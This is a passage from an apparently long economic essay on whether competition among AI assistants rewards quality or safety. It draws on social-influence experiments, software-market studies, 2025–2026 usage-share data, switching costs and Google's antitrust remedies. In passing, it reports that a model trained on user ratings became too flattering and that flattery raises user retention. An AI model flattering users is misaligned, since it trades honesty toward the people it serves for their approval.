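| Random | No | 19% | 0.35 |

When the most popular stories came first, a different story won in each of the four worlds, and two of the winners were of low quality. In two worlds, the winner was the first story anyone recommended. When the best stories came first and people could see their popularity, the same two stories, which were about equally good, won in all four worlds. Social influence still made the winners bigger, but it now helped good stories. However, the website pooled data from all 16 worlds to estimate quality, an advantage that real markets lack.

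The experiment also helps explain where a visible advantage comes from. Position and popularity strongly affected which story people opened, but had no detectable effect on whether they recommended it after reading. Abeliuk and colleagues had expected this from a model of Music Lab in which popularity and position determine what people try, and quality determines what they keep. If people try products in proportion to their popularity, and 50% of those who try A keep it, compared with 40% for B, then 1 + *s* is 50/40 and A's visible advantage is 25%. A hidden difference in safety doesn't change either percentage. Flattery probably raises the percentage who keep an assistant, since people in experiments said they were more likely to return to a flattering chatbot.

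How many products users must compare for popularity to match quality depends on how a site ranks its products. *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues, 2022) models users who each inspect *K* products and pick the best. If the site offers products at random, comparing two is enough for popularity to match quality eventually. If it mildly favours popular products, users may have to compare very many. And if too many users just take the most popular product, popularity won't match quality however carefully the others compare. People who cannot judge safety are like users with *K* = 1, because trying more assistants does not help them pick the safer one.

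### Quality and network effects in software

Songs and news stories have no network effects in the strict sense, and people don't have to choose just one. Software is closer to AI assistants. *Does Quality Win?* (Tellis, Yin and Niraj, 2009) studied 19 markets for personal computer products between 1982 and 1999, including word processors, web browsers and microprocessors. Most had two or three competitors and one dominant brand. The study took market shares mainly from research firms and measured quality using computer magazine reviews, which two trained raters converted to a scale from 2 to 10.

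Tellis and colleagues found that both quality and network effects influenced market share. The leading brand changed often, usually soon after another brand had become the best. The best brands dominated rather than the earliest, and network effects made quality more important. In a summary of the research, Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2014) say better entrants became dominant within three to five years.

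They explain the help from network effects by supposing that some buyers judge quality while others follow their colleagues. The followers then benefit from the judges' choices, and the whole market slowly moves to the best brand. This works only if there are enough judges. Suppose a fraction *f* of buyers always choose the best brand, and each of the others asks three random users and follows the majority. If the best brand has a share *p*, the chance that at least two of the three use it is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, so:

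*p*(next round) = *f* + (1 − *f*) × (3*p*² − 2*p*³)

If the share of buyers who can notice quality (*f*) is 10%, a new brand that is the best on the market climbs from zero to a 17% market share and stops there. If *f* is 12%, the brand eventually takes the whole market. The threshold is one buyer in nine. The share of ordinary users who can notice safety could be close to zero.

Tellis and colleagues also consider a market in which information about quality costs too much for anyone to obtain, a condition that fits safety well. They expect buyers to choose at random, giving all brands equal shares, unless switching is costly, in which case the first brand stays ahead. In both cases, the best brand has no advantage. They don't consider that uninformed buyers might copy one another, which would make the shares unequal but no better matched to quality.

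Critics doubt that the study shows quality beating network effects in general. In the commentary *Quality May Not Win*, Ratchford (2009) objects that the study covers only products that companies chose to launch, so any better product that a company held back because of network effects would be missing from the data. In a commentary alongside Ratchford's, Shugan adds that firms that tried to enter late and gave up are missing too. Ratchford also notes that the study did not measure network effects directly. It found that brands with many past buyers tended to gain share, but word of mouth or software preinstalled on new computers could produce the same pattern. His counterexample is Microsoft's operating systems, which had been dominant for more than 25 years without being clearly better than their rivals.

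The quality scores may also partly reflect popularity. Tellis and colleagues gave their raters a scale whose top category was for "a market leader that offers exceptional performance", and one of the phrases that earned a 10 was that the product was "the big winner". If reviewers used such words partly because a product was selling well, quality would seem to predict market share better than it does. But changes in quality were found to come before changes in leadership, which makes it less likely that this bias explains the whole result.

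Gretz and Basuroy (2013), in *Why Quality May Not Always Win*, repeated the test on the American video game industry from 1995 to 2007. They also found that both quality and network effects mattered, but their importance changed over the life of a product generation. A single average for a whole market can therefore obscure periods when quality matters little.

### Correction goes towards what people notice

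In all of these studies, people could judge the product by using it. Listeners heard a song before they downloaded it, and readers read a story before they recommended it. Software buyers could see whether a spreadsheet was fast and easy to use, and magazine reviewers tested much the same things.

The studies also define quality in a way that would exclude most of safety. In Music Lab and van de Rijt's experiment, the better product is the one more people choose when they cannot see what others chose. By this definition, the best AI assistant would be the one users found most useful and pleasant, and self-correction would bring the market back to it even if it was the most dangerous. Likewise, if users prefer a flattering assistant, an honest one that got ahead by luck would lose its lead.

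Van de Rijt's review describes a wine tasting by Willer and colleagues in which participants first saw ratings that supposedly came from four earlier tasters. All four had rated a wine containing vinegar, which the experimenters had added, above another wine. Participants could taste the vinegar, so only 17% agreed with the ratings. If the experimenters had instead added something harmful but tasteless, participants would have had no reason to disagree.

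## Do usage figures for AI assistants look like those of a copying market?

A copying market should have a few very large winners and a popularity ranking that keeps changing. We can check AI assistants against both predictions, but the firms that publish usage figures disagree widely. Their estimates of ChatGPT's share for May to October 2026 range from 46% to 81%.

### What each figure counts

Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) counts how many different people use each assistant's app or website. By this measure, ChatGPT's share fell below 50% for the first time in March 2026, and TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* gives the firm's figures for May. Zou asked American users in June about each kind of task they do, which yields primary share, the percentage of users who send most of their tasks to a given assistant. The marketing agency Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by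 Market Share November 2026* (2026) compiles estimates of visits to seven assistants' websites. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) covers sessions on websites and apps, a measure that counts people again each time they return.

| What it counts | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users of app or website, May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | 0.30 |
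| Website visits, October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 0.40 |
| Primary share in the US, June 2026 | 58.2% | 25.4% | 7.0% | 0.41 |
| Website and app sessions, September 2026 | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% | 0.67 |

Smaller assistants hardly affect the index, because squaring a small share makes it tiny. In the first row, the assistants outside the top three could together add at most about 0.01.

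Much of the spread comes from multi-homing. Someone who uses three assistants in a month counts as a user of all three, which makes the shares more equal. In Zou's survey, 85.7% of people had used ChatGPT in the past month, 77.4% Gemini and 34.1% Claude. The figures for all eight assistants add up to 292%, so the average person had used almost three. As shares of that total, ChatGPT has 29% and Gemini 26%, and the index is only 0.20. If we count only the assistant each person mainly used, the index for the same 1,999 people is 0.41.

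Sessions have the opposite bias, because they give more weight to people who open an assistant often. Someone who opens an app ten times a day for quick questions counts ten times as much as someone who works with an assistant on a website all afternoon. ChatGPT's website had about 5.9 billion visits in September 2026, but Graphite estimated 61.35 billion ChatGPT sessions on website and app together. If a website visit is the same as a website session, about 90% of ChatGPT's sessions took place in the app, compared with about 70% for its five rivals. Still, figures that leave out apps can be far too low. Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think* argues that they understate AI use by a factor of four or five.

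Even the order of the assistants can depend on the measure. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) ranks Meta AI second in the US by daily app users in September 2026, with 17.7% against Gemini's 17.2%. Only 0.6% of respondents in Zou's survey used Meta AI as their main assistant. The survey took place three months earlier, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. According to Fortune (2026), Grok had 15.2% of the app market in January 2026 but only 3.5% of website visits that month.

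Website figures also miss a good deal of use by design. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study by Similarweb, whose estimates Momentic and Graphite use. Similarweb says the share of traffic it reports across six sites is "not a market-share figure". That share leaves out Gemini's features inside Google Search, Grok inside the social network X, and companies that build Claude into their own software.

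Another widely quoted series, from Statcounter (2026), gave ChatGPT 76.85% in April 2026, based on page views at more than a million websites. It had to leave out Grok because Grok does not identify itself when it sends people to a site. As Momentic points out, this suggests that the series counts clicks from assistants to other websites rather than use of the assistants themselves. Its figure for ChatGPT fell from 80.48% in September 2026 to 51.58% in October, while ChatGPT's share of website visits fell by less than one point. The series would therefore greatly overstate turnover among users of the assistants.

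### Are the shares heavy-tailed?

The shares are skewed on every measure. In the October figures, each assistant has on average about half as many website visits as the one ranked above it, from 56.6% of visits for ChatGPT down to 0.7% for Microsoft's Copilot. The neutral copying model can produce a similar pattern.

But many different curves pass close to seven points. The list also leaves out large Chinese-language assistants such as Doubao, as well as assistants with fewer than about 50 million visits a month, and a heavy-tailed distribution has a great many of these small products.

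There are enough individual AI models to allow a better test. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, publishes how often people and programs download each one. *Learning From the Best* (2026) studied about 67,000 of these models to find which features go with popularity. It then removed the 670 most downloaded and repeated the analysis. The same ten features best predicted downloads, so the findings did not depend on the most popular models. In a purely neutral market, no feature would predict popularity. However, some features may result from popularity, since the makers of a popular model have more reason to document it well.

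Automatic downloads distort Hugging Face's counts, which matters for any test of copying. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models from before 2023 get a disproportionate number of downloads because outdated software keeps loading them automatically. These downloads overstate how popular the old winners are and how long they stay popular. Downloads of new models follow a different pattern. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) shows that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose sharply at first and levelled off after several weeks, and that total downloads differed between models by several orders of magnitude.

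OpenRouter, which resells access to hundreds of models, records actual use. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that a few models and a few apps dominated the platform, while some models were not used at all.

These figures are strongly skewed, but many kinds of distribution would produce such skew. The neutral copying model more specifically predicts roughly equal numbers of AI models in each tenfold band of users, except at the very top. OpenRouter's records could provide a test, although they count tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) instead of users.

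### The ranking of assistants has changed slowly

ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022. Google's assistant, first called Bard and later Gemini, followed in March 2023, and Claude that July. ChatGPT has been the most used of them ever since. Momentic's figures for shares of website visits begin in February 2025, and the last row gives the concentration index that follows from them:

| | Feb 2025 | May 2025 | Oct 2025 | Jan 2026 | Apr 2026 | Jul 2026 | Oct 2026 |
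|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76.5% | 79.0% | 73.1% | 64.5% | 54.7% | 55.3% | 56.6% |
| Gemini | 5.6% | 7.6% | 14.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% | 27.3% | 24.7% |
| Claude | 1.4% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 8.2% | 9.8% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek | 12.1% | 6.3% | 4.2% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Grok | 1.0% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Perplexity | 2.2% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
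| Copilot | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Index | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

The same assistant held first place throughout, and second place changed only once, when Gemini passed DeepSeek in the spring of 2025. Third place went from Gemini to DeepSeek, then to Grok, then to Claude. Some of these changes are too small to mean much. In January 2026, for example, Grok led DeepSeek by only 0.1 points. From April 2026 the order of all seven assistants stayed the same.

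The table shows no turnover in the strict sense, because no new name enters it. But Momentic chose these seven assistants because they were large in 2026 and then traced them back, so an assistant that was popular in 2023 and later failed would not appear.

Individual models come and go much faster. Between May and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the maker of Grok, all replaced the flagship models behind their assistants, while the order of the assistants stayed the same. *State of AI* (2026) found that two DeepSeek models had over half of the use of downloadable models on OpenRouter in late 2024. By late 2025 no such model had more than a quarter, and use was spread fairly evenly over five to seven models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng that found rapid turnover among the leading models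 and their makers.

When a company puts a new model into its assistant, most users get it without choosing anything. Their move to a new flagship is therefore not a sign that they copied one another, or that models are in a copying market while brands are not. These updates also mean that someone who picked ChatGPT in 2023, even after a careful look at its safety, was using a very different system by 2026.

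OpenRouter customers choose the model and can switch by changing one line of code. Even so, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* reports that only 35.8% of apps used two or more models in the latest month, and that the median app sent all its work to one. Some of the turnover therefore probably comes from new apps that start with new models. The platform grew fast enough for that. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), its weekly usage rose more than 13,000-fold, from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. With growth like that, a model can earn more money than ever while its share falls sharply.

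### The copying formula fits too easily

If we rearrange the copying model's equilibrium formula, we can find how many new products per round, *N*μ, would produce a given concentration index *H*:

*N*μ = (1/*H* − 1)/2

For US primary shares, where *H* is 0.41, this gives about 0.7 new products per round. It gives 1.2 for users, where *H* is 0.30, and 0.25 for sessions, where *H* is 0.67. The result varies almost fivefold with the choice of measure, even though all three describe much the same market in the same year.

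None of these numbers is obviously wrong, because nobody knows how long a round is. A rate of 0.7 new products per round means eight or nine a year if people reconsider their assistant monthly, and about 260 if they reconsider it daily. Any index between 0 and 1 corresponds to some value of *N*μ, so an index in that range is not evidence of copying.

The formula also assumes that the market has settled, but the index for website visits fell from 0.60 to 0.40 in 20 months. It fell because two of the assistants grew. The formula would imply that the rate of new products had more than doubled, even though the figures cover the same seven assistants throughout.

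The speed at which market shares changed is better evidence than their skew, and it counts strongly against a market in which everyone is equally likely to be copied. ChatGPT's share of website visits fell from about 78% in August 2025 to 53.7% in May 2026. In such a market with a billion people, chance would barely change a product's share in a year. For chance to move it by 24 points in nine months, the market would have to behave like about 1,000 people who choose daily, or about 30 who choose monthly. Copying could produce that only if a few hubs shaped almost everyone's choices. A simpler explanation is that something favoured ChatGPT's rivals.

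ChatGPT's share of the app market also fell, from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, according to Apptopia data cited by Fortune. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) attributes most of ChatGPT's loss on the web to Gemini, yet Gemini's app grew the slowest of the challengers' apps in the US.

### A growing market is more like an urn

AI assistants went from almost no users to more than a billion in about four years, so most people chose their first assistant recently. The Pólya urn, in which each newcomer copies a random earlier user, suits this market better than a model with a fixed population. It also explains how an early lead could last. ChatGPT had hardly any rivals in its first months, so newcomers who copied earlier users would nearly always have chosen ChatGPT. Once an urn has many users, the shares barely move, and ChatGPT's share did stay between 76% and 79% from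 February to August 2025.

The urn model also fails after October 2025. Website visits to the seven assistants rose from 8.43 billion in that month to 10.68 billion in October 2026, but ChatGPT's visits fell by about 0.1 billion. ChatGPT started with 73% of visits, so it would have gained about 1.6 billion if the new visits had followed existing shares. Gemini gained about 1.5 billion and Claude about 1.05 billion, which together is more than the whole increase. Some of the growth came from people visiting more often rather than from new users, but copying in proportion to popularity cannot explain why the most popular assistant lost visits while the total grew.

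The urn model also predicts smooth growth in a market this large, but Claude's growth came in bursts. Rijo reports that monthly visits to its website rose from 203 million in January 2026 to 824 million in April, and were between 947 and 969 million from May to August. Visits rose another 24% in October, after Anthropic released three new models in just over two weeks. Like the sudden popularity of Dalmatians, these jumps suggest that something other than random copying contributed. New models do not always have this effect, though. OpenAI released one on September 29, but ChatGPT's visits rose only 2% in October, less than in the same month a year earlier.

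Copying may still have mattered in these bursts. If a few thousand programmers switch assistants because a new model is better, and their colleagues follow them, most of the switching is copying even though quality started it. Monthly totals don't distinguish between the two groups.

### Two other ways to get superstars

Economists explained markets with a few huge winners long before anyone applied copying models to them. In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), Sherwin Rosen showed how small differences in talent can produce very large differences in income. Hearing several mediocre singers is no substitute for hearing one excellent singer, so listeners won't settle for a slightly worse one to save a little money. Recordings and broadcasts also let one singer reach almost everyone, so the best can take most of the market.

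Both conditions hold fairly well for AI assistants. Two bad answers to a tax question can't replace a good one, and a single assistant can serve a billion people, although each answer takes some computing power. Suppose Assistant A gets 96 tax questions in 100 right and Assistant B gets 95, at the same price. If everyone could tell which was more accurate, nearly everyone would choose A, and its lead in market share would be far larger than its lead in accuracy.

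Moshe Adler argued in *Stardom and Talent* (1985) that stars can also emerge among equally talented performers. People enjoy music more when they know more about it, and they learn partly by talking to others who know the same artist, so they benefit from listening to someone who is already popular. Similarly, people who use the same assistant as their colleagues benefit from a network effect, and not just social influence, because they can swap tips on how to word a request.

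A split such as 58%, 25% and 7% could come from any of these causes, or from several together. Comparing usage by task helps somewhat to tell them apart. Claude was the main assistant for 7% of Zou's users overall, but for 33% of those who used AI for coding, close to ChatGPT's 39% and well above Gemini's 15%. This fits Rosen's account well, because people can easily check whether code runs. It would also fit copying if programmers mostly copy other programmers. It does not fit a single market in which everyone copies everyone else, because Claude would then have about the same share of every task.

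Different countries are a rough version of the parallel worlds in the Music Lab experiment. In Momentic's country figures, ChatGPT has the most visits among the seven assistants in the US and in 16 of 18 other countries, but the shares vary widely. ChatGPT has 68.2% in the United Kingdom and 43.5% in Italy, where Gemini narrowly leads with 44.8%. In Australia, Gemini has 12.5% and is behind Claude.

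If early luck in each country had decided the outcome, we would expect more countries to have different leaders. ChatGPT leads almost everywhere, which suggests a common cause. That cause could be its well-regarded product or its worldwide head start, which no Music Lab song had. The variation that does exist may not be due to luck, because countries also differ in language, in which phones people own and in which assistants are available.

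### Comparing turnover on short and long lists

A sharper test for copying, which Acerbi and Bentley applied in 2014, compares turnover in lists of different lengths. Under neutral copying, the number of new entries per round grows roughly as ℓ^0.86, where ℓ is the length of the list, so a top 100 should get about seven times as many new entries as a top 10. The innovation rate affects both lists equally and cancels out of the comparison, which removes the main weakness of the older turnover formula.

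If people favour popular products more than in proportion to their popularity, the top places change less often and turnover rises more steeply with the length of the list. Avoiding popular products has the opposite effects. Products that are noticeably better also keep their top places, so a steep rise would be evidence against neutral copying but would not show whether quality or a strong preference for popular products caused it.

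For AI assistants the test breaks down. Counting new entries over the six intervals in the table of website visits gives:

| Length of list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New entries in total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Turnover rises as the list lengthens to the top four, as expected, then falls to zero at the top seven, because a list of all seven assistants can have no new entries. A proper test needs far more products than places on the list.

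OpenRouter's records come much closer. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* assembled weekly figures for every model on the platform from November 2023 to October 2026, so one could compare the top 10, 20 and 50. The results would still need care, because a company that replaces its own model with a newer version creates a new entry without any change in whom customers trust. The test also assumes a constant population, but the platform has grown enormously, and one large app can alter the ranking by changing models. Most importantly, the test would show how software developers choose models, not how most people choose an assistant.

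Turnover among the assistants is highest in the middle of the ranking, which is common in other rankings with few newcomers. *Dynamics of ranking* (Iñiguez, Pineda and colleagues, 2021) compared 30 rankings of things as varied as universities, words, companies and chess players. Only the top was stable in rankings with frequent new entries, but when new entries were rare, the bottom was about as stable as the top and most of the movement took place in between. ChatGPT has likewise stayed first and Copilot last since May 2025, while the assistants between them have changed places.

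Iñiguez and colleagues reproduced these patterns with a model that has only two kinds of random event. Sometimes an item jumps to a random rank and pushes others up or down, at a rate τ. Sometimes a new item replaces an old one, at a rate ν. If the published list contains a fraction *p* of all the items, the chance that an item on it drops off in one period is:

*F* = 1 − *e*^(−ν) × (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *e*^(−τ))

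Here *e*^(−ν) is the chance that nothing replaces the item, and the bracketed term is the chance that it either has not jumped or has jumped to another place on the list. For a top 10 drawn from 100 products, with τ = 0.1 and ν = 0.02, *F* is about 0.10, so the list loses about one product per period.

In this model, nobody copies anyone and no item is better than another, yet it produces stable top positions much like the real ones for most of the rankings. So ChatGPT's long stay in first place is weak evidence that it is better, and equally weak evidence that people chose it because others had.

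## What else keeps a leading assistant ahead?

ChatGPT could have stayed in first place for four years even if no one had copied other people's choice of assistant. Its size may make it more useful, its users may find it hard to leave, or it may suit most people's tasks better than its rivals do. Google and Microsoft can also put their own assistants in front of people who never looked for one. These explanations predict different behaviour when, for example, a rival releases a better model, and we can check some of these predictions against data from 2025 and 2026.

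### Does a larger user base make an assistant better?

People who use an assistant alone gain little directly from its other users. Colleagues who share chats gain more if they all use the same assistant, though they can also share an answer by pasting it into an email. Add-ons could have a larger effect, but only if they don't also work with rival assistants. Good evidence on either effect is scarce. Awan and colleagues cite a 2022 prediction by Bommasani and others that markets for AI models would have minimal network effects, but they did not ask about shared chats or add-ons in their own survey.

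User data could create another kind of network effect. A company learns from its users' conversations and improves the assistant, which attracts more users and provides more conversations to learn from. *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) models competition between firms that learn from customer data. With across-user learning, data from one customer improves the product for everyone, as when each driver's data helps Google Maps predict traffic. With within-user learning, the data improves the product only for that customer, as when a smart thermostat learns how warm its owner likes the bedroom. Within-user learning gives existing customers a reason to stay but doesn't attract new ones, so only across-user learning creates a network effect.

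Even across-user learning may give the leader little advantage. *Is knowledge power?*, by Hagiu and Wright, explains that the advantage depends on data that adds a lot of value, goes out of date slowly and is hard for rivals to replace, and on improvements that rivals can't copy. More data must also keep helping after a company already has plenty. Suppose learning from *n* users adds 10 × *n*/(*n* + *k*) points to an assistant's value, where *k* is the number of users needed for half the possible benefit. Suppose also that the leader has 900 million users and its rival has 100 million. If *k* is 1 million, learning adds 9.99 points for the leader and 9.90 for the rival, which is almost no difference. If *k* is 1 billion, it adds 4.7 points for the leader and only 0.9 for the rival.

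Outsiders do not know *k* for language models, so the dispute over user data is still mostly theoretical. *Layered Data Layered Power* (2026) uses Google's search monopoly to argue that user feedback raises barriers to entry. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) calls such worries about generative AI "unjustified and overstated". Hagiu and Wright, in *Data-enabled learning*, conclude that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary network effects and less likely to lock customers in.

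The record of model quality also suggests that user data is not decisive. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracked which model scored highest on a combined index of tests. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each led for about a year, but rivals began to overtake them in April 2024, and the lead has changed hands more often since. ChatGPT had far more users throughout, so OpenAI should have pulled further ahead if user conversations were the main source of model quality. User data might still improve qualities that these tests miss, such as tone. It can also make a model worse, as when OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' ratings and the model became too flattering.

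Data from many users might matter more for safety than for usefulness. Hagiu and Wright point out that driver-assistance systems need a moderate amount of data to become 90% accurate but far more to handle rare situations such as dust storms, where mistakes can kill. Similarly, a company with a billion users will see a one-in-a-million failure ten times as often as a company with 100 million, which gives it more chances to fix the cause and could make its assistant safer. But users who cannot see the improvement have no reason to join because of it, so the added safety would not increase the company's market share. Any resulting correlation between market share and safety would exist because share improves safety.

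### Most people try several assistants but rely on one

Awan and colleagues present AI assistants as tools that people swap freely. Of the 170 users who gave complete answers, 82.4% had used at least two assistants in the past six months, and 52.9% had used at least three. But this was a convenience sample recruited through posts in online communities (mainly Reddit) and professional networks. Nearly 80% used AI daily, and 28% were software developers.

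On a five-point scale, users rated their satisfaction with Claude at 3.80 and with ChatGPT and DeepSeek at 3.78, and these scores are statistically indistinguishable. Gemini scored 3.51, Grok 3.50, Mistral 3.32 and Llama 2.95. Awan and colleagues think the tie at the top reflects a real convergence in quality, although they admit a five-point scale can hide differences. Only 45 people rated Claude, so its true average could be about a third of a point above or below ChatGPT's. If the top three are equally satisfying, satisfaction can't explain why ChatGPT had more than two and a half times as many users in the sample as either Claude or DeepSeek.

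The assistant people tried first seems to matter more. The 100 users who had begun with ChatGPT rated it 4.16, while the 39 who had tried another assistant first rated it 2.82. Awan and colleagues suggest that people's first assistant sets their expectations. Selection could also explain the gap, because people who began with ChatGPT and disliked it may have left and so given no rating, while people who began elsewhere may keep it only as a second choice. The comparison was exploratory and cannot establish a cause.

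Awan and colleagues call switching costs negligible because anyone can open another browser tab. They inferred this from how many assistants people used and did not measure it. But it may be easy to start using a second assistant and still hard to give up the first. When Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users about a hypothetical 25% price rise, only 20% said they would switch to a competitor, while 43.5% said they would keep their plan. The rest said they would downgrade or stop using AI.

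Zou's US survey distinguished between trying an assistant and relying on it. About four in five users had tried a second assistant, roughly the same share as in the Reddit sample. But only about 43% had different main assistants for different kinds of task, such as coding and personal advice. The Reddit sample's 82% and Zou's 43% therefore differ mostly because the surveys measured different things, rather than because they sampled different people.

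Companies behave similarly. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms on Microsoft's Azure cloud service using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to almost 50% in mid-2025. Yet most of the firms using several models sent over 90% of their work to one of them. Demirer and colleagues, two of whom work at Microsoft, think these firms were mostly experimenting with the others.

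### What people would lose by leaving

An assistant that remembers a user's job, family and unfinished projects can give better answers than one that doesn't. Hagiu and Wright call this within-user learning, and it makes switching to another assistant harder. Zou also lists conversation history, saved preferences and uploaded files among the barriers to leaving. Users want a feature that would add to these barriers. When Awan and colleagues asked which feature people most wanted, long-term memory across conversations came second, after image and video generation.

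We can express the decision to switch in a simple formula. Switching pays if:

*d* × *t* > *c*

Switching to a better assistant is worthwhile only if its monthly benefit, multiplied by the number of months it stays better, exceeds the cost of moving. If the improvement is worth $5 a month to someone and moving would take time worth $40, the new assistant must stay ahead for more than eight months. On OpenRouter, the marketplace for AI models, Demirer and colleagues found that the most used model typically kept first place for only a few months. Someone who expects their current assistant to catch up soon may sensibly stay with it, so rapid progress can make a modest switching cost a stronger deterrent.

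The formula also explains why switching costs matter so much for safety. If users cannot see that another assistant is safer, *d* is zero as far as they know, and even the trouble of creating a new account is enough to keep them from switching.

Businesses that use models through their own software have few saved chats to lose, but they have other reasons not to switch. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that older downloadable models, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, remained in use after newer versions appeared. A plausible reason is that companies had already tested the old model and refined their instructions for it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, analyse a theoretical market where the existing supplier has a similar advantage, because the more a business uses one model, the less it costs to adapt that model later. Companies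 that test models thoroughly for safety have more testing to repeat when they switch, so their caution could keep them with an older and less safe model.

### Defaults and bundles

Google builds Gemini into Android and into services such as Search and Gmail, and Microsoft builds Copilot into Windows and Office. We would expect this to affect how many people use an assistant at all more than how many prefer it. Zou's figures allow a rough check, because dividing an assistant's primary share by its share of past-month users gives the proportion of its users who make it their main assistant:

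| Assistant | Used in past month | Users who make it their main assistant |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.7% | 68% |
| Gemini | 77.4% | 33% |
| Claude | 34.1% | 21% |
| Copilot | 35.0% | 12% |
| Meta AI | 20.5% | 3% |

Copilot and Claude reached almost the same number of people, but Claude's users were nearly twice as likely to make it their main assistant. Meta puts its assistant into WhatsApp and Instagram, yet only about one in 34 of its users relied on it most. Placement seems good at getting people to try an assistant but much worse at making it their favourite. Gemini did better than Copilot or Meta AI, but we don't know how many of its users would have chosen it without Google's help.

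Zou's other findings suggest that many people use Gemini because it is already available to them. People who mainly used Gemini were the least likely to have different main assistants for different tasks (38%, compared with 51% of Claude's main users), even though they also rated the difficulty of switching lowest, at 2.9 out of five. People who stay when switching would be easy are either content or have never thought about switching, and defaults work well on the second group.

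Employers and schools also set defaults. Only 28% of the paid Copilot plans in Zou's survey were personal, compared with 67% for Claude and 79% for ChatGPT. Copilot's share was about twice as high for work as for personal tasks.

An American court has begun to limit Google's default deals. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally monopolised online search. His remedies, a six-year framework according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025), also cover generative AI, which barely existed when the case began in 2020. Under his September 2025 opinion, reprinted in Picker's *Antitrust* (2025), Google may not require partners to place one app, such as Gemini, in order to be paid for placing another, such as Search. It also may not stop them from offering rival AI products.

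The final judgment followed on December 5, 2025. Bloomberg's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) reports that Google must renegotiate each year any contract that makes its search engine or AI app the default on a device. Mealey's *Judge Issues Judgment Outlining Injunctions In Antitrust Suits Against Google* (2025) reports that the judgment also bars Google from requiring companies to distribute its AI products in return for a licence to Google Play, its app store, on devices sold in the United States.

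Google can still pay a phone maker to make Gemini the default assistant, but only for one year at a time. This gives rivals more chances to outbid Google, although the phone maker will presumably choose whoever offers the best terms. It could demand evidence of safety as one of those terms, but competition law gives it no particular reason to.

These limits may change, because both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the government asked the appeals court to reverse the decision that lets Google share search advertising revenue with Apple and others. By October, Google was asking the same court to throw out the monopoly verdict, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The two sides had jointly requested a hearing as soon as December 9, according to Law360's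 *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

### People follow quality when they can see it and need it

Claude's large share of coding tasks suggests that people choose assistants by quality when they can check the results. Ratings from Awan and colleagues' survey are consistent with this. For technical and analytical tasks, users gave Claude 4.00 out of five, ChatGPT 3.65 and Gemini 3.19, though only Claude's lead over Gemini was statistically significant. Defaults can't easily explain Claude's position, since Google has far more ways to put Gemini in front of programmers.

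Demirer and colleagues found that programmers on OpenRouter also switched quickly to each new version of Claude. But the ease of checking answers can't be the whole explanation. OpenRouter customers with legal tasks adopted new models quickly too, although legal advice is harder to check than code. Those with trivia questions were slow to switch, although the answers are easy to look up. An older model may be good enough for trivia. People seem to choose a better model when they can see that it is better and have a use for the improvement.

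Releases of new models provide a more direct test. Demirer and colleagues plotted use of leading models for about 20 days before and after each of several releases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google had released earlier that month, was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models, and it seemed to attract new use instead of taking it from other models. In *Demand for LLMs*, an earlier analysis of OpenRouter, use of new models jumped at once and levelled off within a few weeks.

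These results suggest that better models rarely take many customers from rivals straight away. Yet the leader on OpenRouter changed repeatedly during 2025. Anthropic had about half of all use early in the year, Google had just over 40% by the middle, and xAI gained rapidly from late August. Both findings can be true in a growing market, because a company can keep all its customers and still lose share if rivals win the new ones. For example, open models gained share on OpenRouter after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that use of closed models also rose.

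The comparisons of usage before and after a release can miss people who switch slowly, and the arrival of one large app can look like the effect of a new model. OpenRouter's customers are also mostly app developers, not ordinary users.

### None of these forces rewards safety as such

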